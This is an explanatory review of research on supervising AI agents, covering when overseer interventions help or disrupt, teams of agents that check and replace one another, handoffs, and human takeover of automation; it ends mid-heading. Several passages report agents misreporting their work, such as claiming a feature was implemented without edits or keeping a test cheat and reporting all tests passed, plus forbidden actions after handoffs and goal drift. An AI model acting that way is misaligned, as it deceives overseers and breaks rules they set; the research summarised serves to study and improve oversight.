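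The values of *r* and *d* also have to come from the kind of work the agent will do, because the formula fails when they are measured on one mix of tasks and applied to another. Across HotPotQA and GAIA together, the researchers put GLM's recovery rate at 25% and its disruption rate at 15%, so its break-even failure rate is 38%. GLM fails 66% of GAIA tasks, so the formula predicts a gain of 11 points there, but GLM lost between 3 and 11 points.

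### When preventing a rare catastrophe is worth a lower success rate

The formula treats every failed task as equally bad. To weight them, let *F* be the average harm that a recovery prevents and *D* the average harm that a disruption causes:

net benefit per task = p·r·F − (1 − p)·d·D

break-even failure rate = d·D ÷ (r·F + d·D)

Suppose the web shop's agent does 10,000 jobs a year and would delete customer data in 10 of them. An overseer that pauses the agent before risky steps prevents eight of the deletions but spoils 100 ordinary jobs. The agent completes 92 fewer jobs, so its success rate falls by 0.9 percentage points. If a spoiled job costs £20 and a deletion costs £50,000, the overseer causes £2,000 of harm and prevents £400,000. The overseer is worth using as long as a deletion costs more than 12.5 times as much as a spoiled job.

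The calculation depends on which failures the overseer catches. If it recovers many trivial failures but misses the deletions, *F* is small, however bad the deletions are. *D* also has to include any disasters the overseer causes. If one spoiled job in 100 took down the whole shop at a cost of £500,000, the overseer would do more harm than good.

A short pilot cannot supply these numbers, because fifty jobs would have only a 5% chance of including at least one deletion. Engineers would have to stage such failures in a test copy of the shop.

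### Errors that agents correct themselves

An agent may notice and fix its own mistake. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues examined 1,259 recorded runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs. They found 1,403 errors, of which the agents corrected 725 (52%) without help. In one run, an agent searching for flights typed the departure city into the browser's address bar. It recognised the mistake a step later and soon returned to the airline's site to continue the search.

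| Model | Runs | Errors | Corrected without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | 273 | 201 | 32.8% |

The first three models worked on the same set of desktop and browser tasks. GPT-5 did different web tasks with different software, so its lower figure does not show that it is worse at correcting itself. The newer Claude model made about half as many errors per run as the older one and corrected more of them.

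Most corrections were quick, with a median of two steps on the desktop and browser tasks and three on the web tasks, although the slowest took 78 and 48 steps respectively. An overseer that stepped in at every error would therefore often interrupt an agent that was about to fix the problem. The interruption might do no harm, but at best it would make the fix come sooner.

Waiting has a drawback too, because the agents never corrected the other 48% of errors. In the *RIPPLE* experiment, delaying a critique reduced recovery by 16.9 points and left more previously working tests broken. Duan and colleagues built a system that predicts, at the moment of an error, whether the agent will correct it. The system identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that went uncorrected, depending on the model. They did not test whether intervening in those cases would have helped.

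An agent can also correct one error and still fail its task. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they corrected all their errors, 18% when they corrected some and 21% when they corrected none. Task difficulty may explain part of this gap, since easy tasks are easier to finish and their errors are easier to correct.

### Predicting whether help will help

Correctly predicting that an agent will fail does not show whether the available intervention can prevent the failure. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) paused agents partway through ALFWorld tasks and ran three options from the same point: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, or quitting. Among the points where the agent looked most likely to fail, the handoff was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%, so a high risk of failure did not separate the tasks the expert could save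 from those it could not.

Training the overseer on the results of past interventions solved this, whereas making the risk estimates more accurate did not, because the two kinds of task still had similar scores. In a test on 300 new tasks, with the stronger model GPT-5.4 as the backup agent, the overseer trained on intervention results handed off 35% of the tasks, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. An overseer that predicted failure handed off 48%, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. Handing off every task at the start gave a 40% success rate.

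The advantage was smaller on the researchers' overall score, which penalises failures, handoffs and steps. The better overseer scored only slightly higher than quitting every task immediately.

In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of making an agent look at its surroundings again. They copied a run at one point and continued it with and without the extra look. They also removed most of the randomness in the agent's choices, so a different result was much more likely to be due to the intervention. When the agent's information was correct, the extra look recovered 2 of 106 tasks and disrupted 6. When the researchers had secretly given the agent outdated information, the extra look recovered 17 and disrupted 10.

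They then trained an overseer to make the agent look again only when this seemed likely to help. It gave a predicted disruption twice the weight of a predicted recovery, equivalent to setting *D* at twice *F*. Success rose from 70.3% to 73.3% over 300 runs, with 11 recoveries and 2 disruptions, and the overseer never interrupted an agent whose information was correct. A simpler overseer, which intervened whenever something looked unusual, raised success by 2 percentage points with about as many interventions. The difference between the two overseers could be due to chance.

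### Limiting false interventions

An overseer can also reduce disruptions by waiting until it has enough evidence. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, use a monitor made of simple rules, such as one that fires when an agent repeats an action and the tool returns an error. Healthy runs sometimes trigger these rules too, so a single alarm is not enough. The system treats each step as a bet that the run is in trouble:

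1. The evidence starts at 1.
2. It grows by about 7% at each step where the monitor fires and shrinks by about 23% at each step where it does not.
3. The system intervenes if the evidence reaches 100.

With these numbers, gains and losses balance on average if the monitor fires 78% of the time, which makes the bet fair. A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever turning £1 into £100. So a healthy run that triggers the monitor at most 78% of the time has at most a 1% chance of an intervention, however many times the system checks. In general, a threshold of 1/α limits this chance to α.

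The overall rate of false interventions can exceed 1%, because the monitor fires more often than expected in some healthy runs. Chen and colleagues allowed for this in 10% of healthy runs when they chose their rules. The guarantee also assumes that future runs resemble the training runs and that removing one training run would not change the learned rules much.

The test covered 120 runs of a coding agent, 98 of which would have failed without intervention. The system stopped 29 of those failing runs and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. Its false-intervention rate was therefore 13.6%, but with so few successful runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%. The system reduced the amount of text the model processed by 34%, which saves money. It could only stop runs, so it rescued no failing tasks, and the number of successes fell from 22 to 19.

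The method is also slow. Even if the monitor fires at every step, the evidence takes 73 steps to reach 100. That delay is acceptable for an agent wasting money on a hopeless task but far too long for one about to delete a database.

### Supervisors that helped

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported benefits from intervening more selectively. Their SupervisorAgent, described in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, steps in only after an explicit error, repeated actions or an overly long tool result. It can give the agent a hint, correct or shorten the result, or have another agent check the facts. If the agent is repeating itself for a good reason, the supervisor can let it continue.

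SupervisorAgent ran on the same agent software and GAIA benchmark as the Intervention Paradox study, but with a stronger model. The success rate stayed at 50.9%, while the amount of text processed fell by 30%. Success rose on three other benchmarks and fell slightly on two. Lin and colleagues attribute some of the losses to the supervisor cutting too much from long results. They did not count recoveries and disruptions separately, so the unchanged rate on GAIA may result from equal numbers of both.

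*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that supervision can recover failing tasks. Its system waits until a run has failed, works out where it went wrong and gives the agent guidance for another attempt. In one banking task, the agent had to deposit a cheque before closing an account but kept leaving out the amount, and the useful guidance was to include it. The system can also remind the agent during the new attempt if it drifts from the guidance. It spaces out these reminders and normally stops them once the agent has made the necessary corrections.

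The researchers tested AgentTether on 123 customer-service tasks that an agent had failed. Letting the agent retry up to three times fixed 53. Adding the diagnosis and guidance raised that to 74, and adding the reminders raised it to 85. The reminders helped because the agent tended to drift from its guidance. Without them, 99% of attempts followed the guidance at first, but only 71% still did by the fifth step and fewer than half after the thirteenth.

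The reminders also did some harm. On the banking tasks, adding them caused 3 failures where guidance alone had worked, though it rescued 13 tasks where guidance alone had failed. The agent received about 29 reminders on each of the 3 failed tasks, compared with about 11 on each rescued one. In the failed tasks, repeated reminders around a necessary action seem to have made the agent keep changing its plan instead of carrying the action out.

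*Wink* (Nanda, 2026) describes a system at Meta that watches coding agents and gives them specific advice when they ignore instructions, get stuck or misuse a tool. In a live trial, sessions with the system had fewer failed tool calls and needed less intervention by engineers. The paper also reports that the system resolved 90% of the problems that needed a single intervention, but this figure leaves out problems that needed more than one and doesn't account for any work that was going well until the system disrupted it. The live trial is stronger evidence because it compares sessions with and without the system.

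These systems mostly respond to a fault that has already appeared, and they tell the agent what to change. The critic in the Intervention Paradox study instead acted on a prediction, often at the agent's first step. *Sentry* (2026) describes a similar approach to these systems that uses the type of failure to decide whether to intervene and which past lessons to offer. AgentTether also has the advantage of starting only with failed runs, which makes *p* equal to 1 in the formula and leaves no successes to disrupt. But someone has to know that the run failed, and the agent has to be able to start again. In a real bank, the failed attempt might already have moved a customer's money.

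### Small models and isolated tasks

The failure rate in these experiments depends heavily on the test conditions. Qwen-3-8B completed 6% of ALFWorld tasks in the Intervention Paradox study, while the slightly larger Qwen3-14B completed 81% in Xiao and colleagues' experiment when its information was correct. The first agent could take 15 actions and the second 64, which probably explains much of the gap. A tight limit on actions makes the agent fail more often and makes each interruption more disruptive, because the agent has fewer actions left to recover.

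Most of the agents were also small or old by current standards. The newest were GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.7-max, from the spring of 2026, and developers have since released much stronger models. Stronger agents fail less often, so an overseer has fewer failures to fix. If an agent fails 5% of its tasks and an overseer recovers half of those, the overseer raises the success rate only if it disrupts fewer than 2.6% of the runs that would have succeeded.

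Stronger agents may also cope better with interruptions, which would lower *d*. The existing results do not settle this. MiniMax did better alone than Qwen-3-8B on all three benchmarks, but the critic hurt its performance far more. With AgentTether, reminders on the banking tasks added 12 points for Qwen3.7-max and 5 for GPT-5.4. A company that changes its agent's model would have to measure *r* and *d* again.

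The benchmarks are even less informative about emergencies. A disrupted HotPotQA run produces one wrong answer, and nothing gets worse while the agent thinks. Each agent also works in its own copy of the environment, so a bad intervention cannot affect other users. The web shop's restart would have counted as a success in such a test, because it cleared the slow query and the test would have had no other customers to reconnect.

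## Experiments on teams of AI agents that check and replace one another

Developers often split a task among several AI agents. One may investigate a problem, another fix it and a third check the fix. If one gets stuck, another can take over. Each agent relies on what the others have written, so a mistake by one can mislead the rest.

### How an error passes from one agent to the next

Suppose the web shop has a team of three agents. Checkout is slow because the database is overloaded, but the first agent misreads a timeout and writes "the payment provider is down" in the team's log. The second agent reads the log and switches the shop to a reserve provider. The third reads the same log, confirms that switching is the right response to a provider outage, and approves the work.

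The wrong statement entered the team's *shared context*, the text that every agent reads before acting. The second agent treated it as fact, and the third judged the repair without testing it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which one agent's output becomes the next agent's input, so an unchecked error can reach every later agent.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two examples from teams of agents that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. In one, later agents settled on a confident probability without checking that earlier agents had found substantial evidence. In the other, agents criticised one another's estimates, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view.

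The first mistake can also be hard to find. In the coding runs that *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examines, the decisive step was usually the one where the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis, often during a harmless step such as reading a file. Older AI judges tended to pick a later symptom, such as the faulty fix. Judges based on GPT-6 picked the step where the agent stated its diagnosis in full, but they also identified a "decisive" mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

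### What goes wrong in teams

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied 1,642 traces (full records of what the agents wrote and did) from seven systems for running agent teams. Human experts listed 14 types of failure, and their agreement on how to apply the list scored 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled all the traces.

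Failures of checking were almost five times as common as lost information. Missing or incomplete checks accounted for 8.2% of failures and wrong checks for 9.1%, while loss of the conversation history accounted for 2.8% and agents withholding information from one another for 0.85%. Other types of failure include agents repeating steps and ignoring the task's instructions.

These shares do not rank the causes of failure, because a check can only miss an error that something else caused, and a false statement that reaches every agent intact does not count as lost information. The traces also can't show how many errors the checks caught. An earlier version of the paper gave different shares, so the exact percentages matter less than their rough sizes.

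The list comes from teams whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that each keep their own private context. These agents have no shared history to lose, but one may never discover that another has the skill it needs, or may delegate work and then fail to use the result.

### Error growth under different team structures

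*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. In the first, agents worked independently, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, agents discussed the task in rounds. In the third, a coordinator assigned work to the other agents and reviewed what they sent back. The fourth also had a coordinator and let the agents message one another.

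| Structure | Average success rate | Error growth in traces |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Peers | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Coordinator | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator and peer messages | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text in the traces, of how much extra work the team's errors created, not of how many more tasks independent agents failed. Kim and colleagues found that failed tasks grew only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Once the researchers allowed for other features of the teams, such as how efficiently they worked, error growth by itself had no clear relation to success. The figures are a reason to have somebody compare the agents' answers, but not a way to predict how much harm a team will do.

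Coordinators caught errors. Single agents left out something already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for teams with a coordinator. But teams also made errors that a single agent cannot make, such as misreading another agent's message. These occurred in 1.8% of cases for teams with a coordinator, 3.2% for teams with peers and 12.4% for teams with both.

Teams helped most with financial analysis, where a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time, a team of peers 60.9% and a team with a coordinator 63.1%. The work could be split easily, with one agent following regulatory news, another reading company filings and a third assessing the effect on operations. Teams of peers also did slightly better than a single agent on web research (34.7% versus 31.8%) and office tasks (66.4% versus 62.9%).

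Every kind of team did worse than a single agent at crafting objects in Minecraft, a task that requires a few steps in a fixed order. Success fell from 56.8% for a single agent to 34.6% for the best team and 17.0% for independent agents. In one example, a team gave separate agents the jobs of looking up a recipe, checking the inventory and crafting the object, although only the last agent's work was necessary. All the teams also did slightly worse at repairing software.

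Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget, so every message between agents left less for the task. A backup agent with its own budget would avoid this handicap. Even so, the study's most robust result was that teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A checker is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. If a question has four options and both models pick at random among the wrong ones, they will match a third of the time. On one public leaderboard, models matched about 60% of the time. The overlap was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models that shared a developer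 or a base architecture.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a broader measure, which also counts agreement on right answers and the probability each model gave to each option. It has this form:

overlap = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The measure corrects for accuracy because two models that each get 90% of questions right must agree on at least 80% of them, even if their mistakes have nothing in common. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than expected from their accuracy, and 1 means that they always agree. The paper found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

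An invented example shows how overlapping errors affect a backup model. Two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 100 wrong. Both are wrong on 50 of the questions, and on 30 of those they give the same wrong answer. If the second model checks the first by comparing its own answers, it will dispute 70 of the first model's mistakes, approve the other 30, and dispute 50 correct answers.

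Suppose a backup model would correct 50 of the first model's wrong answers but get wrong 50 that the first model got right. Always using the backup's answer would leave the number of correct answers unchanged. Disagreement between two equally good models is a useful warning, but something else, such as a test or a person, has to decide which answer to use. A second copy of the same model would share more of the first copy's weaknesses than a different model would, though it might succeed by luck where the first copy failed.

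Choosing a different model reduces this overlap but can make the team perform worse overall if the second model is weaker. In Kim and colleagues' web research tests, teams with a coordinator did 12.6 percentage points worse on average when they mixed models than when they used only the stronger one, while mixed teams of peers did 2 points better. The two studies of overlap did not test agents in the middle of a task, so overlap on exam questions may not carry over exactly to failures such as deleting the wrong file.

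### Taking over unfinished work

Most experiments on one agent inheriting another's task date from 2026. They cover coding and simulated office work fairly well, but there is little research on takeovers in a live system that keeps getting worse while the new agent works out what is happening.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, found that switching to a different model for only the last turn of a conversation can help or hurt performance. On a test of following instructions, the effect on the success rate ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 13.

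KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks and gave its files to a successor. Some successors also received notes or a full log of the first agent's work. At 110 of these points, the task was unfinished. At 61, the first agent had already solved it, so the successor only had to avoid breaking the solution. At the other 10, the first agent had broken something that used to work.

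| Successor | Information received | Unfinished tasks completed (of 110) | Solved tasks broken (of 61) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Files only | 26 | 7 |
| Qwen | Files and full log | 30 | 4 |
| Gemma | Files only | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma | Files and full log | 26 | 2 |
| Devstral | Files only | 15 | 14 |
| Devstral | Files and full log | 27 | 3 |

With only the files, Devstral broke almost as many solved tasks as it completed unfinished ones. With the log, it completed nine times as many as it broke. These results compare the takeover with leaving the files as they were, so they do not show whether the first agent would have finished if left uninterrupted.

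Logs and notes also reduced the successors' typical number of steps by 20% to 59%, because the successors had less to rediscover. But some notes left out a crucial detail, such as the exact test to run, and some successors trusted a mistaken interpretation despite instructions to verify the notes.

Replacing an agent with a stronger one doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in five simulated environments, including airline and retail customer service. Working alone, GPT-5.4-mini had an average success rate of 58.5%, and the stronger GPT-5.5 had 69.6%. When GPT-5.5 took over from GPT-5.4-mini partway through, the rate was 58.9%, almost the same as for GPT-5.4-mini alone.

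One of their examples is an agent that has to pay an invoice and send the receipt. The first model pays and then hands over. If the second model starts again, it pays twice, and if it takes the payment as proof that the task is complete, the receipt never goes out. Deng and colleagues built a handoff that guards against both mistakes:

1. Before the new model makes any plans, the system lists what is settled (the payment) and what remains (the receipt).
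2. The new model submits a plan for all the remaining work.
3. The system rejects the plan if it repeats a finished action or omits a remaining one.
4. The system carries out the plan and accepts the task as complete only when it has evidence that each action worked.

Giving GPT-5.5 the list raised success from 58.9% to 62.1%. Success rose to 65.4% when the model first had to plan all the remaining work, and to 70.8% when the plan was also checked before any action took effect. The full method cost about a third as much as using GPT-5.5 throughout. However, the method depends on a complete list, and in an audit the system missed 6 of 68 required changes. Later checks blocked four of these cases, but the system wrongly reported the task as complete in the other two.

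### Information that arrives but goes unused

An agent that takes over a task may receive everything it needs and still misjudge how much of it is done. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) had six models continue 739 simulated tasks. The table gives the share of tasks in which GPT-5.4 met every requirement.

| Information given to GPT-5.4 | Met every requirement |
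|---|---|
| Written summary | 42.8% |
| Most recent part of the transcript | 44.7% |
| Structured record of decisions, actions and remaining work | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| The correct current state, supplied by the researchers | 85.3% |

The full history contained what the model needed to work out the current state, so much of the gap between the last two rows comes from failing to work it out. Models repeated an address update that their structured record listed as complete in 2 of the 114 runs that the researchers checked for this error. The advantage of structured records also depended on the scoring. When the researchers also required the order's status to match, five of the six models did worse with the record than with the recent transcript, although most of these differences could be due to chance.

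Handoffs can also weaken a rule. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), agents that received the task's state directly never took a forbidden action. After a normal handoff, the rule had lost its binding force in all 48 runs, and the agent took a forbidden action in 54.2% of them. A light summary weakened the rule in 25% of runs but led to no forbidden actions, so checking only the outcomes would have missed this. Restoring all the missing information brought forbidden actions back to zero.

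### Accepting flawed work

Work that looks finished may be the hardest for another agent to take over. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 198 cases in which an agent had declared a task complete but failed hidden tests. They gave five newer agents the files and the original request, without saying that anything was wrong, and compared the results with the same agents' attempts from a clean start.

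Every agent did 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points worse with the inherited work. On the larger set of coding tasks, Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 72.2% to 20.0% and GPT-6-Sol from 65.6% to 33.5%. The inherited work was usually almost right, though, and in this set the typical case already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests.

The agents examined the earlier changes but rarely questioned them. Depending on the agent, between 59% and 88% of failed runs ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start, although the agents passed most of those tests when they began from a clean copy. No agent discarded the inherited changes and started over. In one run, Gemini looked at the changes, ran the visible tests and submitted the work without editing any files, but said in its final message that it had implemented the requested feature.

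Recognising the defect did not always prevent failure. In 11 of 30 sampled failed runs, GPT-6-Sol named the defect and tried to repair it, while three of the other agents each did so in at most 2 of 30. A backup agent called in after an alarm would know that something was wrong, so these results apply most directly to routine handoffs and to failures that nobody has noticed.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tests newer models on sessions in which a weaker model has already done something improper, such as cheating on a coding test. The newer model often pointed out the cheat but kept it. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 kept a bad line of code and reported that all tests passed, while GPT-6 Astra removed the line. In a similar case, Astra left an improperly edited test in place, but Opus restored the original. Showing the newer model exactly what had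 changed had mixed effects.

Goals can also carry over from one agent to the next. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer models kept to their assigned goal in a simulated stock-trading task, but often drifted from it when they inherited an earlier agent's context.

### Starting again

A fresh start can avoid these inherited mistakes. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models the difference for a task with *T* steps, all of which must succeed:

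chance of success = (1 − error rate per step)^T

An agent's error rate rises on the next try if the failed attempt stays in its context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that, in a model fitted to coding data, the error rate was 7.1 times higher after a failure. Treating each retry as a fresh start overstated the chance of succeeding within three tries by 17.4 percentage points.

For example, an agent with a 2% error rate per step has an 82% chance of completing ten steps. After a failure, its error rate rises to 14.2% and its chance of success falls to 22%. It has an 89% chance of succeeding within three tries, compared with 99% if each try began with a clean context.

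The success of a new attempt depends partly on which parts of the failed one remain. In the small models that *Feedback That Backfires* studied, the text of the failed action did more damage than the error message. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) found that written summaries of an abandoned coding run biased the new attempt toward the old faulty reasoning, but passing on the code edits worked better than starting with nothing.

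This seems to conflict with the *Handoff Debt* experiment, in which full logs helped, but the runs were different. KC and Budathoki interrupted agents at set points whether or not the agents were in trouble, whereas the abandoned runs were ones that a monitor predicted would fail. The next agent is more likely to pick up a wrong diagnosis from a log if the run was already failing because of one.

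Restarting too readily also stops runs that would have succeeded. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* estimates that restarting every run at the tenth step would lower the success rate by 7 percentage points for this reason. A restart is also safe only if the earlier actions can be undone, which is true of code edits but not of the invoice payment.

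## Experiments on people who take over from automation

Companies that run AI agents usually keep a person as a last resort. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this person may be poorly prepared. The paper is about industrial plants, where designers automated what they could and left the rest to an operator. The operator's remaining work was to watch the automation and take over when it failed.

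The operator therefore had to handle the hardest cases while out of practice, because the automation now did the routine work that maintains skill. Watching the automation doesn't replace that practice, and even a motivated person can't pay close attention for long to a display on which almost nothing happens.

It also takes time to work out what state a process is in. Bainbridge noted that some operators who ran plants by hand came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who responds to an alarm has to act without that preparation. In the web shop, an engineer who used to tune the database every day might now log in only when the AI agent has failed to fix a fault, perhaps on the busiest evening of the year.

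Bainbridge's paper is an argument and not an experiment, but other researchers have since tested much of it.

### Losing track of the situation

Psychologists use the term *situation awareness* for noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together and predicting what will happen next. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) tested whether automation reduces it. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying rules. The experiment compared five levels of control: the person decided alone, the program made suggestions, the program acted if the person agreed, the program acted unless the person objected, or the program decided everything.

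The program then failed, and the participants had to decide without it. Those who had lost situation awareness took longer to decide. Participants lost the most awareness under full automation and less when they had kept a part in the decisions. Under automation they still noticed the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that people process information less actively when something else is making the decisions.

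An engineer with a live log of an AI agent's actions could be in the same position, having seen every command without knowing why the shop is slow. The experiment found that people made decisions more slowly, but it didn't measure accidents. Keeping people involved in each decision seems to be the remedy, but it gives up some of the time that automation saves.

### Taking control of a car

Driving researchers have run far more takeover experiments than anyone else, because some automated cars require the driver to resume control on request. They usually measure *take-over time*, the time from the request to the driver's first action, such as braking or steering.

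*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 of these studies. Drivers responded sooner on average when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration and not just a light. They also responded sooner when they were not holding a device or looking at something else. Age had no consistent effect.

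Average takeover times can be misleading, because the conditions with slow averages also had the widest spread. Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the researchers, point out in their presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages, and that the collisions are among these outliers. They also stress that the analysis covered how fast drivers took over, not how well.

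In a simulator experiment, drivers who were busy on a tablet computer decided and reacted faster when the warning was shorter, but their decisions and reactions were generally worse. A driver can grab the wheel almost at once and still not know whether the next lane is free. The pilots of Air France 447, which crashed in 2009, had to take control and work out what was wrong at the same time.

Most of this research concerns emergencies. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers take to resume control when nothing is urgent. They put 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph and asked them to take over at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. According to the engineering magazine Eureka, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres in the shortest time and 800 metres in the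 longest. Drivers with a second task took longer.

Drivers with time to spare may use it to look around, so a slow takeover isn't necessarily a bad one. The danger is that a system hands over control before the slower drivers are ready. In The Engineer, Stanton advised designing for the full range of response times rather than the mean or median. If the web shop's engineers take a median of five minutes to respond and the agent gives up control after five minutes, then in half of the handoffs nobody will be in charge of the database until an engineer responds.

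### Over-reliance and alarm fatigue

Supervisors may also fail to notice that automation needs help, or notice and respond badly. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on this in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They distinguish *complacency*, which is checking automation too little, from *automation bias*, which is following its advice without looking for other evidence.

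Complacency appears in both novices and experts when several tasks compete for their attention, and simple practice doesn't remove it. Automation bias leads people to miss a problem because the system didn't warn them, or to do something wrong because the system recommended it. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, and it affected teams as well as individuals. Parasuraman and Manzey explain both complacency and automation bias by how people allocate attention. Someone with plenty of other work has little reason to keep checking a machine that is nearly always right, so checking less can be sensible most of the time but disastrous when the machine fails.

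*Alarm fatigue* is close to the opposite problem, in which people stop responding to warnings because so many are false. Suppose the web shop's agent attempts 10,000 tasks and fails 100. An automatic overseer raises an alarm on 95% of the failures and, by mistake, on 5% of the healthy tasks:

true alarms = 95% of 100 = 95

false alarms = 5% of 9,900 = 495

The overseer judges 95% of tasks correctly, but about 84% of its alarms are false. An engineer who finishes her current job before checking an alarm will therefore lose nothing about five times in six.

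These habits lead to different mistakes. An engineer who trusts the agent too much sees no alarm and does nothing while the database fails. An engineer with alarm fatigue sees the alarm but gets to it late. An engineer with automation bias may intervene too hastily. If the alarm comes with a button marked "restart database", for instance, the engineer may press it without checking how many customers are connected. More alarms could help the first engineer but would worsen alarm fatigue, and neither more alarms nor faster ones would prevent the hasty restart.

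### A handoff that reduced medical errors

The best evidence that a better handoff prevents harm comes from hospitals, where one doctor passes patients to another at the end of each shift. Starmer, Spector and colleagues, in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), tested a method called I-PASS with resident doctors (doctors in specialist training) at nine hospitals. The letters stand for the five parts of a handoff:

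- **Illness severity:** how sick the patient is and whether the patient is getting worse.
- **Patient summary:** what has happened so far and the current plan.
- **Action list:** what remains to be done, by whom and by when.
- **Situation awareness and contingency plans:** what might go wrong and what to do if it does.
- **Synthesis by receiver:** the incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions.

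The incoming doctor learns from the contingency plan what to watch for, and both doctors can use the synthesis to catch a misunderstanding before one of them goes home. The programme also included training, feedback from senior doctors who observed handoffs, and a campaign to keep the method in use.

The study covered 10,740 patient admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries from medical care fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Although the training took time, the extra information barely lengthened spoken handoffs, which went from 2.4 to 2.5 minutes per patient. Doctors spent about as much time with patients as before.

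The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, with no control group. Errors might have fallen because of other safety work, or because staff were more careful while researchers were counting mistakes. Injuries that doctors could not have prevented barely changed (3.0 per 100 admissions before and 2.8 after), which makes it less likely that the later patients were healthier. The fall in errors was statistically significant at six of the nine hospitals. Because the hospitals introduced the whole programme at once, the study can't separate the effect of the five-part format from the effects of the training and observation.

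### How often people interrupt AI agents

Many people who supervise AI agents correct them mid-task. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, watched 19 professional developers use a coding agent on 33 real problems in software they knew. The developers solved about half. Those who worked in small steps and corrected the agent as they went did better than those who handed over the whole problem. But the developers chose their own approach, so the problem or the developer may partly explain the difference.

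People differ widely in when they intervene and whether they give control back. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent and found four styles. Some people hardly ever intervened. Some stepped in early and briefly, then gave control back. Others alternated with the agent throughout, and a fourth group stepped in rarely and late but then usually finished the task themselves. People intervened to correct mistakes, to break the agent out of a loop, to deal with awkward menus, or because something the agent did made them realise what they wanted.

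People seem to move from approving each action to watching for trouble as they gain experience. The Decoder reports, from Anthropic's usage figures for its coding agent Claude Code, that new users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often. This could be a sensible adjustment, since someone who knows the agent may recognise trouble without approving every command. Anthropic also describes a less flattering cause in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, saying that constant requests lead to "approval fatigue" and people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

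*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 57% said they watched the agent and intervened when necessary. Yet 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a secret file, without looking closely. This share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61%) than among the others (67%). The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), while 34% mentioned a risky command. The data are self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

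*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) uses records of the actual behaviour of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Fatigue or growing trust could explain this pattern, but the agents' code may also have improved over the same period.

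### How well they find the fault

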